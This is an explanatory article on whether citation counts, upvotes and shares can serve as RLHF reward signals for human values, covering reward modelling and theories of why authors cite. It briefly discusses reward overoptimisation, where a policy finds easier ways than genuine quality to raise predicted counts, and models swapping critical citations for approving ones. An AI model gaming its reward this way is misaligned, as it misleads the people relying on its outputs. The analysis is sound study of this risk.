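# Citations, Upvotes and Shares as Reward Signals for Learning Human Values

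## How counts of approval become a reward signal

An endorsement metric is a public count of acts that look like approval, such as citations, upvotes, likes or shares. Language models learn part of their behaviour from records of what people prefer. Since 2025, several teams have used endorsement metrics as those records, training models to write things that would score well on them. Whether this teaches a model anything about human values depends on how far the counts capture endorsement, a person's judgement that a view is right or worth holding. People can notice, use or enjoy a view without endorsing it.

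The attraction of approval counts is mostly practical. Preference data usually comes from people paid to compare a model's answers, and it is expensive. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of collecting it well at hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. Around $500,000 buys a fairly small contract, typically delivered in weekly batches over six weeks, and vendors often cannot keep up with demand. It is cheaper to have another AI model make the comparisons, and academic work finds that this performs about as well, although Lambert notes that leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. But a model's comparisons are only indirect evidence of what people prefer, and collecting direct evidence from raters still costs money.

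Millions of citations and votes already exist. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) started from 2.1 million papers on arXiv, a public server where researchers post their work, and used their citation counts to build 720,341 comparisons. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training recipe became standard, used comparisons from paid labelers on only 33,000 prompts.

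Tong and colleagues have a second reason for preferring counts to paid ratings. A paid rating is one person's preference, and they argue that individual preferences alone cannot reflect those of a community. They call the citation count a "community verdict" and appeal to David Hume's idea that a standard of taste can come from the joint verdict of qualified judges.

### What the counts are

A citation is a reference in one scholarly work to another. A paper's citation count is the number of later works that refer to it. Citation databases count each citing work once, even if it criticizes the paper.

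An upvote is a click that raises the standing of a post or comment. Researchers have drawn heavily on votes from Reddit, a discussion site divided into topical communities called subreddits, and Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. Both sites also have downvotes, which lower the score. In the Reddit data behind *VPO* (2024), a paper on using vote totals in training, the score is upvotes minus downvotes plus one. A comment with 30 upvotes and 12 downvotes therefore scores 19, the same as a comment with 18 upvotes and no downvotes, even though only the first divided its readers.

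A like is a one-click reaction on a social network, usually with no negative counterpart. A share sends the item to the sharer's followers, so it increases the audience as well as the count.

### Learning from paid comparisons

Developers feed these counts into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF exists because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, whereas most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers have since added many other training stages around it, but its core has three steps.

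The first step is to collect comparisons, in which a model writes two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks one. Some developers also ask raters how strong the preference is, on a scale of up to eight points, but they commonly reduce the reply to a plain choice before training. Both answers may be wrong, but the choice still carries information about which is less wrong.

Next, developers train a reward model to predict the choices. This is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i$ and that choices are a noisy reflection of those strengths. If the score $r_i$ is the natural logarithm of the strength, the probability that a rater prefers item $i$ to item $j$ is

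$$P(i > j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

Suppose answer A has a score of 1.1 and answer B a score of 0. Their strengths are then about 3 and 1, so the predicted chance that the rater picks A is three in four. Scores of 11.1 and 10 would give the same prediction because, as Lambert points out, only the difference between the scores matters.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices more probable. It does this by reducing a loss, which for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model gave A a probability of 0.75, the loss is about 0.29 when the rater picks A and about 1.39 when the rater picks B, and the correction to the scores is three times as large for B. The procedure doesn't record *why* the rater chose one over the other. The reward model can learn the reasons only so far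 as they show up in the text, and it can reduce the loss just as well by rewarding any other feature that happens to go along with being chosen.

The last step trains the policy model, the model whose outputs the developers want to improve. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score is now the reward signal: the number that training pushes the policy model to increase. Developers do not let it do so freely. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, so that the quantity training maximises is

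$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy model and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of it from before this stage. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two models' probabilities for the same text have moved. It is zero when they agree exactly. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving: Lambert explains that a larger $\beta$ holds the policy model closer to its starting point and a smaller one gives it more freedom to chase reward. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a change that adds 2 to the average score at a divergence of 5 is worth 1.5 overall. A change that adds 3 at a divergence of 20 is worth only 1, so training favours the smaller improvement.

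As of 2026, most RLHF systems use this penalty, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It is meant to limit overoptimisation, which in bad cases produces repeated text or sudden switches of language that the reward model still scores highly.

### Putting a count in the rater's place

The developer uses counts in the first step, by taking two existing items and labeling the one with the higher count as preferred. The labeled pair has the same form as a rater's choice, so the rest of the process can stay the same.

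Raw counts would make poor labels. A paper from 2015 has had ten more years to collect citations than one from 2025, and citations are more common in some fields than in others. Developers therefore pair items that are alike in field, date or context, and label the one with the higher count "preferred".

Tong and colleagues match papers from the same subcategory and a similar date, and keep a pair only if the gap is at least 8 citations and at least 30% of the higher count. Papers with 20 and 12 citations pass. Papers with 100 and 80 fail, because 20 is only a fifth of 100, and so do papers with 10 and 3, because the gap is one citation short. The "community" in the resulting data is less general than the word suggests, since 83% of the pairs come from physics. (Their reward model learns by earning a reward for each correct prediction, where the standard recipe would use the Bradley-Terry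 formula. The division of labour is the same: one model learns to judge papers, and its judgements then train a policy model that proposes research ideas, with a drift penalty in the objective.)

Votes need a different sort of matching. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset holds 385,000 preferences from 18 subreddits, each comparing two comments that reply to the same post. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) sets out the labelling rule, under which a comment counts as preferred if it has the higher score *and* was written later. The timing condition helps because an earlier comment has had longer to gather votes, so its lead might reflect only its head start. *KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026) instead labels single Reddit comments, counting one as a success if its score reaches 40% of the score of the comment above it.

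A label that records only which item won leaves out the margin. A paper that wins by 8 citations and a paper that wins by 800 are both labelled "preferred" in training. *VPO* describes one way to keep this information, which is to use the two vote totals to set how strongly training should favour the winner.

Replacing raters' judgments with citation counts also changes where the comparison comes from, whatever the formula. A paid rater has seen both answers side by side, usually with written instructions about what "better" means. Possibly nobody has compared the two papers in a citation pair. The people who cited one may never have opened the other, and none of them was asked which was better. The dataset's builder made the comparison afterwards by subtracting one paper's count from the other's.

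### An earlier use of votes

Votes were used to train reward models before ChatGPT existed. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic were short of human feedback, so they tried training their reward models on public data first. They built 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange, 1.1 million from a hand-picked list of subreddits and 1.4 million from Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism. In each Reddit pair, the comment with more upvotes counted as the better one. They scored each Stack Exchange answer as $\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})$, rounded to a whole number, plus one if the asker had accepted it. Before that extra point, an answer with 3 upvotes scores 2 and an answer with 7 scores 3, but answers with 100 and 120 upvotes both score 7, so those two form a pair only if the asker accepted one of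 them.

With just 500 pairs of task-specific data to learn from afterwards, models above roughly a billion parameters did significantly better with this practice than without it. The benefit was smaller with 5,000 pairs. Surprisingly, the reward models transferred better when Askell and colleagues labelled each answer separately as good or bad instead of ranking one answer over another, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points at 500 pairs. Their explanation was that models often have to unlearn a ranking learned from public data when the next task ranks things differently. In this 2021 work, votes provided preliminary training, and a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset determined what the reward model finally rewarded. The reward models of Tong and colleagues and of Scott and Roberts have no such second stage, so they learn what to reward from the counts.

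### The argument in four assumptions

RLHF rests on some large assumptions even when the raters are paid. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists several, including that human preferences exist, that all of them can be measured, and that a higher reward score corresponds to better behaviour. The word "value" is also ambiguous. In reinforcement learning it means a numerical estimate of future reward, while in discussions of alignment it means a moral or ethical principle, which is the meaning the case for endorsement metrics depends on. Lambert complains that papers on RLHF do not always distinguish the two.

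Researchers can train a model on counts without claiming anything about values. Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it can be expected to receive, so citations measure impact by definition. Using a count to represent something beyond itself, such as a community's verdict or what people care about, is harder to justify because it requires four assumptions. These assumptions build on one another. If the first is false, for example, a total that satisfies the second is an accurate count of something else.

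1. **The act expresses endorsement.** When people cite, upvote, like or share something, they do it because they judge it right or worth holding. This is false if they often have other reasons, such as pointing out an error or passing on a joke.

2. **The total reflects people's separate judgements.** A count of 500 stands for something like 500 people who each made up their own mind. This is false if people add to a count because it is already high, or because the author is famous.

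3. **Wide endorsement shows what people value.** If very many people endorse a view, that is good evidence about what matters to them. This is false if crowds regularly approve of things that their own members, when asked what they want, would reject.

4. **The count still tracks all this when a model is trained to raise it.** A policy model that earns higher predicted counts does so by producing more of what people value. This is false if there are easier ways to earn them.

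## What endorsing a view means, and why authors cite

The first assumption requires that citations, upvotes and shares express endorsement, and whether they do depends on what endorsement is. People can endorse only what they can hold as a view, such as a factual claim, a theory, a recommendation or a standard for judging other things. The claim "these melting points are accurate" is a view, but a table of melting points is not. The definition also covers views that a person judges "worth holding" without believing them. For example, a physicist may adopt a hypothesis as the best one available and expect to replace it.

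A rough test of whether someone shared an article to endorse its view is to imagine that they become convinced the view is wrong. They would then have a reason to take the share back if they had shared the article because they agreed with it, but not if they had shared it because their friends were discussing it.

### Near neighbours of endorsement

The most obvious mistake is to confuse attention with endorsement. Haustein, Bowman and Costas (2015), in *Interpreting "altmetrics"*, sort what people do with scholarly work online into access, appraisal and application, with engagement generally rising in that order. Saving a paper in Mendeley, a program for organising references, is a form of access. They cite a survey of 679 Mendeley users in which only 27% had read everything in their libraries. The rest had saved some papers whose contents they could not judge.

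Using something takes more than noticing it, but a chemist can use the melting points in a paper and still think its theory is nonsense. Giving credit for priority means judging that someone had an idea early. A biologist who credits Lamarck with an early theory of evolution usually also thinks he was wrong about how evolution works. People can enjoy something without judging whether it is right or wrong.

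People also act out of agreement with a group. Someone who upvotes whatever their own side posts endorses the side, and may never have considered the particular view. Citations can work the same way. *Disciplinarity and the Rhetoric* (White, 2014) quotes the sociologist Nigel Gilbert's observation that authors, by choosing which papers to cite, show allegiance to the part of the field that thinks those papers deserve citing. Gilbert added that these citations could be "affirmative or negational", so an author can also show membership of a group by attacking the papers it attacks.

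Then there is the judgement that something deserves to be seen. An upvote is a natural way to say "more people should read this", and people can think that of a question, a piece of bad news or an instructive mistake. (Some forums now let readers vote on agreement and quality separately.)

### Six hard cases

Suppose a medical review cites a retracted drug trial to warn readers not to rely on it. The trial's citation count goes up by one, even though the reviewer endorses the view that the trial is unreliable, which is nearly the opposite of what its authors wanted people to believe.

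A biochemist who measures protein by the method in Oliver Lowry's 1951 paper, and cites the paper, endorses the view that the method is accurate enough for this job, which is a narrower view than that the paper is important. The biochemist would drop both the method and the citation on learning that the method wasn't accurate enough, so this case passes the rough test. But in a laboratory where everyone uses the method and nobody has compared it with the alternatives, the biochemist may have adopted even that narrow view more from colleagues than by judging the method.

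An economist who cites a rival to rebut them rejects the rival's view, but usually thinks it matters enough to answer, since people rarely rebut work they consider negligible. A model trained on many such citations could learn something about which questions a field finds important, but nothing about which answers the field accepts.

People usually upvote a joke because they find it funny. A joke can also express a view, and some people will upvote a joke about landlords because they dislike landlords. But a landlord who upvotes it because it's funny adds the same point to the score, so the score doesn't distinguish agreement from amusement.

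Upvotes for good arguments are trickier when the voter rejects the conclusion. Such a voter endorses the view that the comment argues well, which is a reasonable thing for a model to learn. The model can learn it if people on both sides upvote each other's good arguments, because the effects of the conclusions then roughly cancel out over many comparisons and the effect of argument quality remains. If few people do this, the comparisons mostly show which conclusion was popular.

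Sharing a post to mock it resembles citing the retracted trial, since the sharer endorses the view that the post is foolish. But a share also brings new readers to the post, which a citation does only weakly, and some of those readers may like it sincerely.

In nearly all of these cases the person judges some view to be right, but it is often a view about the item, and they ignore or reject the view in the item. Developers attach the count to the item. When they label the winner of a matched pair "preferred", the label applies to its whole text, and the data doesn't record which view people judged to be right.

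### Citations as repayment

Since at least the 1960s, scholars have argued about why authors cite, and Nicolaisen's *Citation Analysis* reviews their main answers. A high citation count means something different under each answer.

The oldest theory is the normative one, which grew out of the work of the sociologist Robert Merton. Scientists give their findings away by publishing them, and colleagues who use the findings give them recognition in return. A citation is the smallest and most common form of this recognition. Merton thought that four norms governed science: findings belong to the community, scientists judge claims by impersonal criteria, they do not work for personal advantage, and they scrutinize every claim, including their own. An author who followed these norms would cite whatever they had used, whoever wrote it, and would not add citations to flatter people.

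The best argument for the theory is that scientists enforce the practice it describes. Supervisors teach it to students, referees look for missing sources, and colleagues treat unacknowledged borrowing as a kind of theft. Baldi also found some direct evidence in citations among astrophysics papers on celestial masers. Authors mostly cited work close to their own in subject, date and theoretical approach, with little apparent concern for who had written it. Nicolaisen notes that other researchers have questioned Baldi's method.

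If the normative theory is right, a high citation count means that many later authors owed the work something. That would make counts useful for measuring influence, but it only partly supports assumption 1, because people can owe a debt to a claim they think is false. Merton accepted this, describing a reference as "a pellet of peer recognition" for a knowledge claim, "accepted or expressly rejected" (quoted in *The Anna Karenina principle*, Bornmann and Marx, 2011). Most authors presumably build on work they consider sound, so debt and endorsement will often coincide, although the theory doesn't require them to.

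Critics doubt that authors cite all the work that influenced them. The biologists Michael and Barbara MacRoberts read 15 randomly selected papers in the history of genetics, a subject they said they knew, and worked out which earlier work had influenced each one. They estimated that the papers needed at least 719 references to cover those influences, but the papers had 216, or 30%.

Defenders of citation analysis, among them Nederhof and Van Raan, reply that single reference lists are unreliable but that large numbers of them still show valid patterns. This is a fair reply if the errors are random, but not if authors tend to leave out the same kind of influence, because a larger sample then only measures the wrong total more precisely. Merton himself identified one such omission, which he called obliteration by incorporation. Haustein and colleagues explain that an idea can become so much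 a part of accepted knowledge that authors no longer formally cite its source. A field may therefore have stopped citing the views it endorses most completely.

### Citations as persuasion

Gilbert's "Referencing as Persuasion" (1977) became the standard statement of the rival, social-constructivist theory. Gilbert argued that authors have to convince readers that a new result is valid and worth their time, and do so partly by citing work those readers already respect. They tend to cite papers seen as "important and correct", sometimes cite erroneous ones in order to challenge them, and avoid trivial ones. They may also cite a respected paper that has little to do with their own, to borrow some of its standing. The sociologist Bruno Latour added a defensive purpose: anyone who attacks a paper full of references has to weaken the cited papers too, or at least risks having to.

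In this theory, an author cites papers in the hope that readers will regard them as authoritative, and can do so without having a view of the papers. A high citation count would then mean that many authors expected their readers to respect the work. Assumption 1 fails because a citation reflects the author's guess about what other people endorse.

The citation total might still be informative. If authors guess well, the community does hold heavily cited papers in high regard, which is close to the "community verdict" that Tong and colleagues want from citation counts. But authors presumably base their guesses partly on what others have cited, and Gilbert held that citing a paper contributes to the consensus in its area. If so, the citations are not separate judgements, and the problem is with the second assumption rather than the first.

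Brooks asked 26 researchers at the University of Iowa to rate seven possible motives for each of about 900 references in their recent articles. Persuasiveness was the most common motive, giving credit was the least important, and about 70% of the references had more than one motive. The information scientist Howard White cautions that these researchers almost certainly took "persuasiveness" to mean helping to build a case, which is normal and honest.

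White separated two unflattering claims about citing that people had lumped together as persuasion. One is that authors misrepresent the works they cite, and the other is that they cite famous names to gain credibility. Tests have given the second claim little support. White found that authors cite people at every level of reputation and, if anything, slightly prefer the less eminent. Moed and Garfield reasoned that authors with short reference lists keep the references they need most, so if authors cited mainly for authority, shorter lists would contain a higher proportion of authoritative papers. In all four fields they examined, from molecular biology to engineering, shorter lists contained a lower proportion. Bornmann and Marx count four empirical studies that bear on the two theories of citing, and three of them give more support to the normative one.

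These results are evidence against the cynical version of Gilbert's theory but are consistent with the mild version. Authors do choose references that help their case. But an author with an honest case will often believe the papers that support it, so a persuasive citation can also be an endorsement. The theory's weakness is that it doesn't explain how to identify which persuasive citations are endorsements.

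### Cited works as symbols

Henry Small studied what authors use highly cited chemistry documents to stand for. He found that different authors very consistently cited the same document for the same idea. He concluded in 1978 that such documents had become "standard symbols" for particular ideas, methods or data, so citing one is rather like using a technical term.

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), for example, contains several influential concepts, including paradigm, normal science, anomaly and scientific revolution. In *Citation concept analysis (CCA)*, Bornmann, Wray and Haunschild (2019) searched for words tied to each concept in the sentences where later authors cited the book. Over 80% of the citations that mentioned any of these concepts were about the "paradigm", the framework of theory that a scientific field accepts until a revolution replaces it.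 This held across disciplines and over time.

In Small's account, a highly cited work has become common shorthand for an idea. This doesn't support assumption 1, because people can use the same shorthand to affirm an idea or to deny it. A philosopher who cites Kuhn to call paradigms a muddle is still using his work as shorthand for the concept. Bornmann and colleagues point out that the account fits both older theories, since an author may cite Kuhn because the research relied on the concept or because a likely referee is fond of it. The account is therefore incomplete, as it explains what a citation refers to but not why the author made it.

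Haustein and colleagues note that repeated citing can reduce a complex text to a few standard sentences, which may distort the original and may drift over time. Even when citing authors endorse a view, they may be endorsing only those sentences. A developer who trains a model on citation counts pairs their approval with the text of the original work, most of which they may not have had in mind.

### References as signals

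Nicolaisen finds both older theories inadequate and proposes his own, drawn from evolutionary biology. The biologist Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle holds that animals believe one another's threats when making them is dangerous. An animal that displays itself to a rival invites attack, which is too great a risk for one that could not survive a fight. Zahavi and later modellers added that such signals need to be honest only on average. Some bluffing can persist if it is rare enough that receivers still gain by trusting the signals.

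On this theory, a reference list is a display of the same kind. Each reference lets a knowledgeable critic check the author and catch them out. Latour imagined a reader who does not know the cited literature and so is easy to impress. Nicolaisen answers that real readers include editors, referees, specialists and, above all, the people the author has cited. An author who misrepresents sources takes a much greater risk with these readers than an honest author does, and this keeps citing honest "to a tolerable degree".

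A high count would then mean that many authors were willing to risk some of their reputation on how they used the work. This is a better defence of citations as data than Merton's, because it relies on self-interest rather than virtue. But self-interest keeps authors honest only about what they drew on and what the source contains. A fair rebuttal meets that standard as well as a tribute does, and a critic who checked them could fault neither. Assumption 1 gets only indirect support, from the risk an author takes by pretending to build on a paper.

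Tahamtan and Bornmann (2017), in *Core Elements in the Process of Citing Publications*, note that nobody has formally tested the theory. They also report that Nicolaisen himself expects more deceit in young fields, which have fewer skilled critics. The theory works only if people check references, and a study by Broadus suggests that many don't check even their own. A 1975 textbook on sociobiology got one word wrong in the title of a 1964 article. Broadus found that 23% of 148 later papers citing both works repeated the wrong title. Some of those authors may have read the article but copied its details from the textbook. Still, so many people copied the mistake and got it past their referees that giving a reference seems to carry little risk.

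### The range of recorded motives

Researchers have also collected the reasons authors cite. In 1962 Eugene Garfield, who launched the Science Citation Index the following year, listed fifteen, from "paying homage to pioneers" to disputing others' claims to have been first. Drawing on later studies, Tahamtan and Bornmann describe thirteen types. Agreement is central to the type they call affirmational, and to part of another in which authors use a work to back up a statement or report results that confirm it. Authors need not agree with a work to cite it for criticism, for contrast with their own results or as further reading. The remaining types include citing a founder, a method, a concept or some background. Authors who cite for these reasons probably think well of the work more often than not, but they need not.

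Researchers who classify citations disagree about whether perfunctory ones express approval. A perfunctory citation refers to a work that had little or no influence on the citing paper, and it usually appears without comment, often in a string of others. Chubin and Moitra, in 1975, counted these citations as a kind of affirmation, while Bornmann and Daniel, in a 2008 review, put them in a separate category. Anyone who trains a model on raw citation counts in effect follows Chubin and Moitra, but goes further by also counting open criticism as approval.

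Some motives for citing a paper have little to do with its content. Authors cite friends, advisers and former employers, and sometimes a person they expect to referee their own paper. Different authors cite the same paper for different reasons, and the reasons can change as the paper ages. In *What Do Citation Counts Measure?*, Tahamtan and Bornmann (2019) reviewed 41 studies published between 2006 and 2018 and concluded, as Bornmann and Daniel had for earlier decades, that authors cite papers for very different scientific and non-scientific reasons.

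Such lists have limits, since a researcher who classifies citations by reading the surrounding text has to infer the motive. Asking authors may not reveal it either. Nicolaisen argues that people are often partly unaware of why they found one source relevant and passed over another, because the conventions of their field are too familiar to notice. He therefore wants explanations of citing to start from the habits of whole disciplines. If he is right, a high citation count may owe a good deal to the field's citing customs, whatever each author thinks of the work.

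Paul Wouters, a theorist of citation, argued that a citation gets its meaning from the analyst who counts it, and that analysts should study what citation counts correlate with instead of why authors cite. This could appeal to a developer, because if highly cited papers tend to contain good ideas, the citing authors' motives hardly matter. Nicolaisen replies with an example from the philosopher Michael Devitt. Suppose someone occasionally sees a muddy zebra and thinks "horse". The thought then correlates reliably with the presence of either a horse or a muddy zebra, so the correlation alone cannot make it a thought about horses. Similarly, citation counts rise with agreement, dispute and mere convenience, so a developer who wants to measure agreement needs other evidence to identify it. The correlation between citation counts and quality is also only low to moderate in the few studies that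 cover the whole range of papers, instead of comparing the most and least cited.

Garfield claimed only that citation counts measure the utility or impact of a piece of work, and "nothing about the reason for its utility or impact". Citing authors can find a work useful in this sense while thinking it wrong, so his claim is much easier to defend than assumption 1.

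## How many citations record influence, criticism or a refuted finding

The more common the other motives for citing are, the more they weaken assumption 1. If nineteen citations in twenty expressed agreement, a developer could treat the rest as noise. Researchers have estimated the proportions by asking authors about their own references and by classifying the sentences in which citations appear. They have also tracked what happens to a paper's citations after someone shows that its finding is doubtful or wrong.

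### What authors say about their own references

For *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (2022), Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues emailed 63,049 researchers who had published a paper in 2015 and asked each about two of the paper's references. The 9,380 who finished the survey (about 15%) rated 17,154 references in 15 fields, from oncology to the history and philosophy of science. The main question was how much the reference had influenced the research choices in their paper, on a scale from 1 (the paper would have been very similar without it) to 5 (it had motivated the whole project).

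Excluding self-citations, 53.6% of references scored 1 or 2. A reference that scored 2 had typically prompted a sentence or so in the discussion. Only 17.6% scored 4 or 5, meaning they shaped at least a core part of the paper, such as its theory or method. Authors found many references too late for that. According to *Status drives how we cite* (2020), an earlier version of the same paper, they found about 58% of their references before the project began or during its early stages, and the rest during the analysis, the writing or peer review.

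The 54% figure probably overstates how weak the average citation is. The survey sampled papers equally from every level of popularity, but a few popular papers receive a disproportionate share of real citations, and authors rated those papers as more influential. The survey also covers only the minority of authors who replied.

The survey can show that most citations record little influence, but it can't show how many record agreement, because an author who spent two years trying to refute a paper could honestly rate its influence a 5.

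The same data also offer some support for using citation counts, because citations to famous papers were more likely on average to reflect major influence. Teplitskiy and colleagues estimated that a reference with a single citation had a 6.2% chance of having had major influence (a 4 or 5) on the author citing it, compared with 15.6% for a reference with 1,000 citations and 20.6% for one with 10,000. (These estimates hold the author and several other factors fixed, so they are not directly comparable with the overall 17.6%.) This is the opposite of what one would expect if people mainly cited famous papers for show. If so, a paper with 1,000 citations has probably had more than ten times the influence of a paper with 100.

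Most individual citations are weak evidence of influence, but a very high citation count may understate a paper's influence. The understatement does no harm when a developer compares papers in matched pairs, because the more famous paper would also be the more influential one.

Citation counts are less reliable for comparing ordinary papers. Tong and colleagues accept pairs as close as 20 and 12 citations. If each citation independently has a 9% chance of recording major influence, which is roughly what the estimates imply for papers of this size, the paper with 20 citations would have more major-influence citations in about 55% of such pairs. The two would tie in 23%, and the paper with 12 would be ahead in 22%. Such a label is still better than a coin toss, and errors can average out over many thousands of labels, but a single label is weak evidence of which paper had more major influence.

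In an experiment within the survey, Teplitskiy and colleagues randomly chose 15% of the questionnaires to show the reference's citation count and where that count ranked it in its field. Respondents rated the reference against others in the field on a percentile scale, where 50 meant a typical paper. For references in the less-cited half, seeing the count lowered ratings of overall quality by about 3 points and of generalizability by about 5. Ratings of novelty and significance also fell. Validity ratings fell by about 2 points, which could be chance. For references in the more-cited half, seeing the count made little difference.

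These effects are small, but they may be larger outside the survey, since the respondents had already cited the papers and many probably knew roughly how popular they were. The experiment suggests that people's opinion of a paper depends partly on its citation count, which is a problem for anyone who defends the count as a measure of that opinion.

People who did not see the citation counts rated references from the more-cited half only 4.7 points higher for overall quality and 3.1 points higher for validity, the survey's closest scale to correctness. The true gap may be wider, because people rated only papers they had chosen to cite, which excludes those they thought too poor to cite. Still, among papers that people cite, popularity seems only weakly related to whether those who use them think they are sound.

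### How often authors criticize what they cite

Asking authors is slow, so other researchers have trained software to classify the citing sentences. Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl (2015), in *The incidence and role of negative citations in science*, studied all 762,355 citations in 15,731 articles from the *Journal of Immunology*. Immunologists first labelled 15,000 citing sentences. They marked a citation as negative if it reported a failure to replicate the earlier work, or a disagreement or inconsistency with it, and marked everything else "objective". A naive Bayes classifier then learned how often each feature of the wording occurred under each label. It used these frequencies to choose the more probable label for each new sentence, treating the features as independent.

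The classifier found 18,304 negative citations, or 2.4% of the total. About 7.1% of the cited papers (10,405 of 146,891) received at least one. Catalini and colleagues checked 2,860 citations in mathematics papers by hand and found a similar rate of 1.7%.

Papers that drew criticism had more citations than papers that drew none, presumably because people scrutinise work they have noticed. Compared with papers of similar age and earlier citation counts, criticised papers received fewer citations only after eight years or more, and then only slightly fewer.

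*The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2024) examines over 3,000 letters disputing papers, all published in leading journals. The letters disproportionately targeted highly cited papers, and the study found no evidence that they changed how often those papers were later cited. Few people cited the letters, so many later authors may not have known about them. A critic therefore adds a citation to the disputed paper and, on this evidence, does little to discourage others from citing it.

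Catalini and colleagues gave their classifier only two labels, and "objective" covers anything from warm agreement to a passing mention, so the 97.6% of citations with that label are not necessarily endorsements. Newer classifications separate support from mere mention. In *AI-Powered Citation Classification*, Jangid and Chakravarty (2025) collected figures for 3,151 journals from scite, a citation index that uses a language model to sort citing sentences. Of 250 million citations, 4.3% supported the cited work, 0.5% contrasted with it and 92.6% only mentioned it.

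Supporting citations thus outnumber contrasting ones by more than eight to one, which gives assumption 1 some support. This ratio covers only the roughly one in twenty citations where the author takes an identifiable side. Authors who merely mention a work may well agree with it, but we can't tell from the citing sentence.

The rates also depend heavily on definitions. In *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021) searched 145 million citing sentences for phrases such as "no consensus" and "controversy", keeping only searches whose results were valid at least 80% of the time. With this strict standard, they missed a good deal of disagreement and found it in just 0.31% of sentences. The rate was about ten times as high in the social sciences and humanities (0.61%) as in mathematics and computer science (0.06%).

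In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) got a far higher figure for natural language processing. They used a language model to label 132,913 citations in 1,746 papers and found that 19% were contrasting. Their definition of contrasting included citations of any rival method that the new paper tried to beat. Researchers in this field routinely compare their systems with older ones, often respectfully, so many of these citations don't mean that the researchers think the older work is wrong.

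| Source | What it classified | What counted as critical | Critical | Supporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalini and colleagues | 762,355 citations in immunology papers | Disagreement, inconsistency or failed replication | 2.4% | Not separated |
| Lamers and colleagues | 145 million citing sentences, all fields | Set phrases about disagreement or controversy | 0.31% | Not separated |
| Jangid and Chakravarty | 250 million citations, Elsevier journals | Conflicting findings, criticism or other interpretations | 0.5% | 4.3% |
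| Liu and colleagues | 132,913 citations in language-processing papers | Contradiction, rival methods and baselines to beat | 19% | 21% |

All of these methods can find only criticism that authors put into words. In immunology, 84% of negative citations appeared in the results and discussion sections, compared with 42% of other citations. Catalini and colleagues suggest that authors may mostly dispute findings, or may criticize theories and methods in subtler language that the classifier misses. Authors may also hold back for social reasons. The immunologists were more likely to criticize people in their own circle of co-authors, whose work they presumably knew well, but less likely to criticize people who worked within 150 miles. One explanation Catalini and colleagues offer is that attacking a local colleague in print has social consequences.

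Language models may make open criticism rarer still. Liu and colleagues removed the citing sentences from their papers and asked six models to write replacements and choose their own references. Between 10.7% and 17.2% of the models' citations were contrasting, compared with 19% of the human ones. The models replaced 12.5% to 31.1% of the human contrasting citations with supporting ones. If researchers accept such drafts without much thought, future counts will include citations that sound approving but don't reflect anyone's judgement.

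### Disagreement that leaves no citation

Authors can also reject a paper by not citing it. Steven Greenberg, a neurologist, documented a case of this in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009). He traced the claim that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, is also produced in and damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. He collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations between them that bore on it. Of these citations, 636 supported the claim and 21 were critical, about 3%, which is close to the rate Catalini and colleagues found.

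The evidence was weaker than those figures alone would suggest. Ten papers had tested the claim on patients' muscle, and six of them had results that weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers, all from one laboratory, received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten, or about 50 each, compared with about 2 each for the other six. Authors didn't mention the unfavourable results, and Greenberg found no paper that argued against them.

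Some of the remaining support came from misreading. One of the six papers had found no trace of the protein in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirming the claim. Elsewhere, authors cited a hypothesis as established fact. Review articles then passed the claim on, and 63% of all citation chains in the network ran through a single review.

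Greenberg chose this claim himself, so the case doesn't show how common such distortion is. It does show that criticism of a claim can be rare even when the evidence against it is strong. Matched pairs would also work badly here. If a developer had paired the typical supportive paper with the typical unfavourable one, the citation gap would easily have passed Tong and colleagues' filter, and the supportive paper would have been labelled as the preferred one.

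There is some evidence that misreading is widespread. In *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025) matched about 13 million citing sentences with the closest claim in the cited paper and scored how accurately each sentence conveyed that claim. They found that when an earlier paper has misrepresented a source, later papers that cite both tend to misrepresent the source too, which they call a telephone effect.

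A short letter from 1980 reported that only 4 of 11,882 hospital patients without a history of drug dependence had abused the opioids they were given. By 2017 it had over 600 citations, fewer than a fifth of which mentioned that the patients were in hospital. Many authors cited it as evidence that prescribing opioids was safe much more generally. They may sincerely have believed this, but the letter did not claim it.

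### Findings that fail to replicate

If citations express a judgement that a finding is right, findings that hold up should attract more of them. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, tested this with 80 papers from psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Three large projects had between them repeated an experiment from each paper. A repeat counted as a success if it found an effect in the original direction with a p-value of 0.05 or less, meaning that if there were no real effect, a result at least as strong would arise by chance at most one time in twenty.

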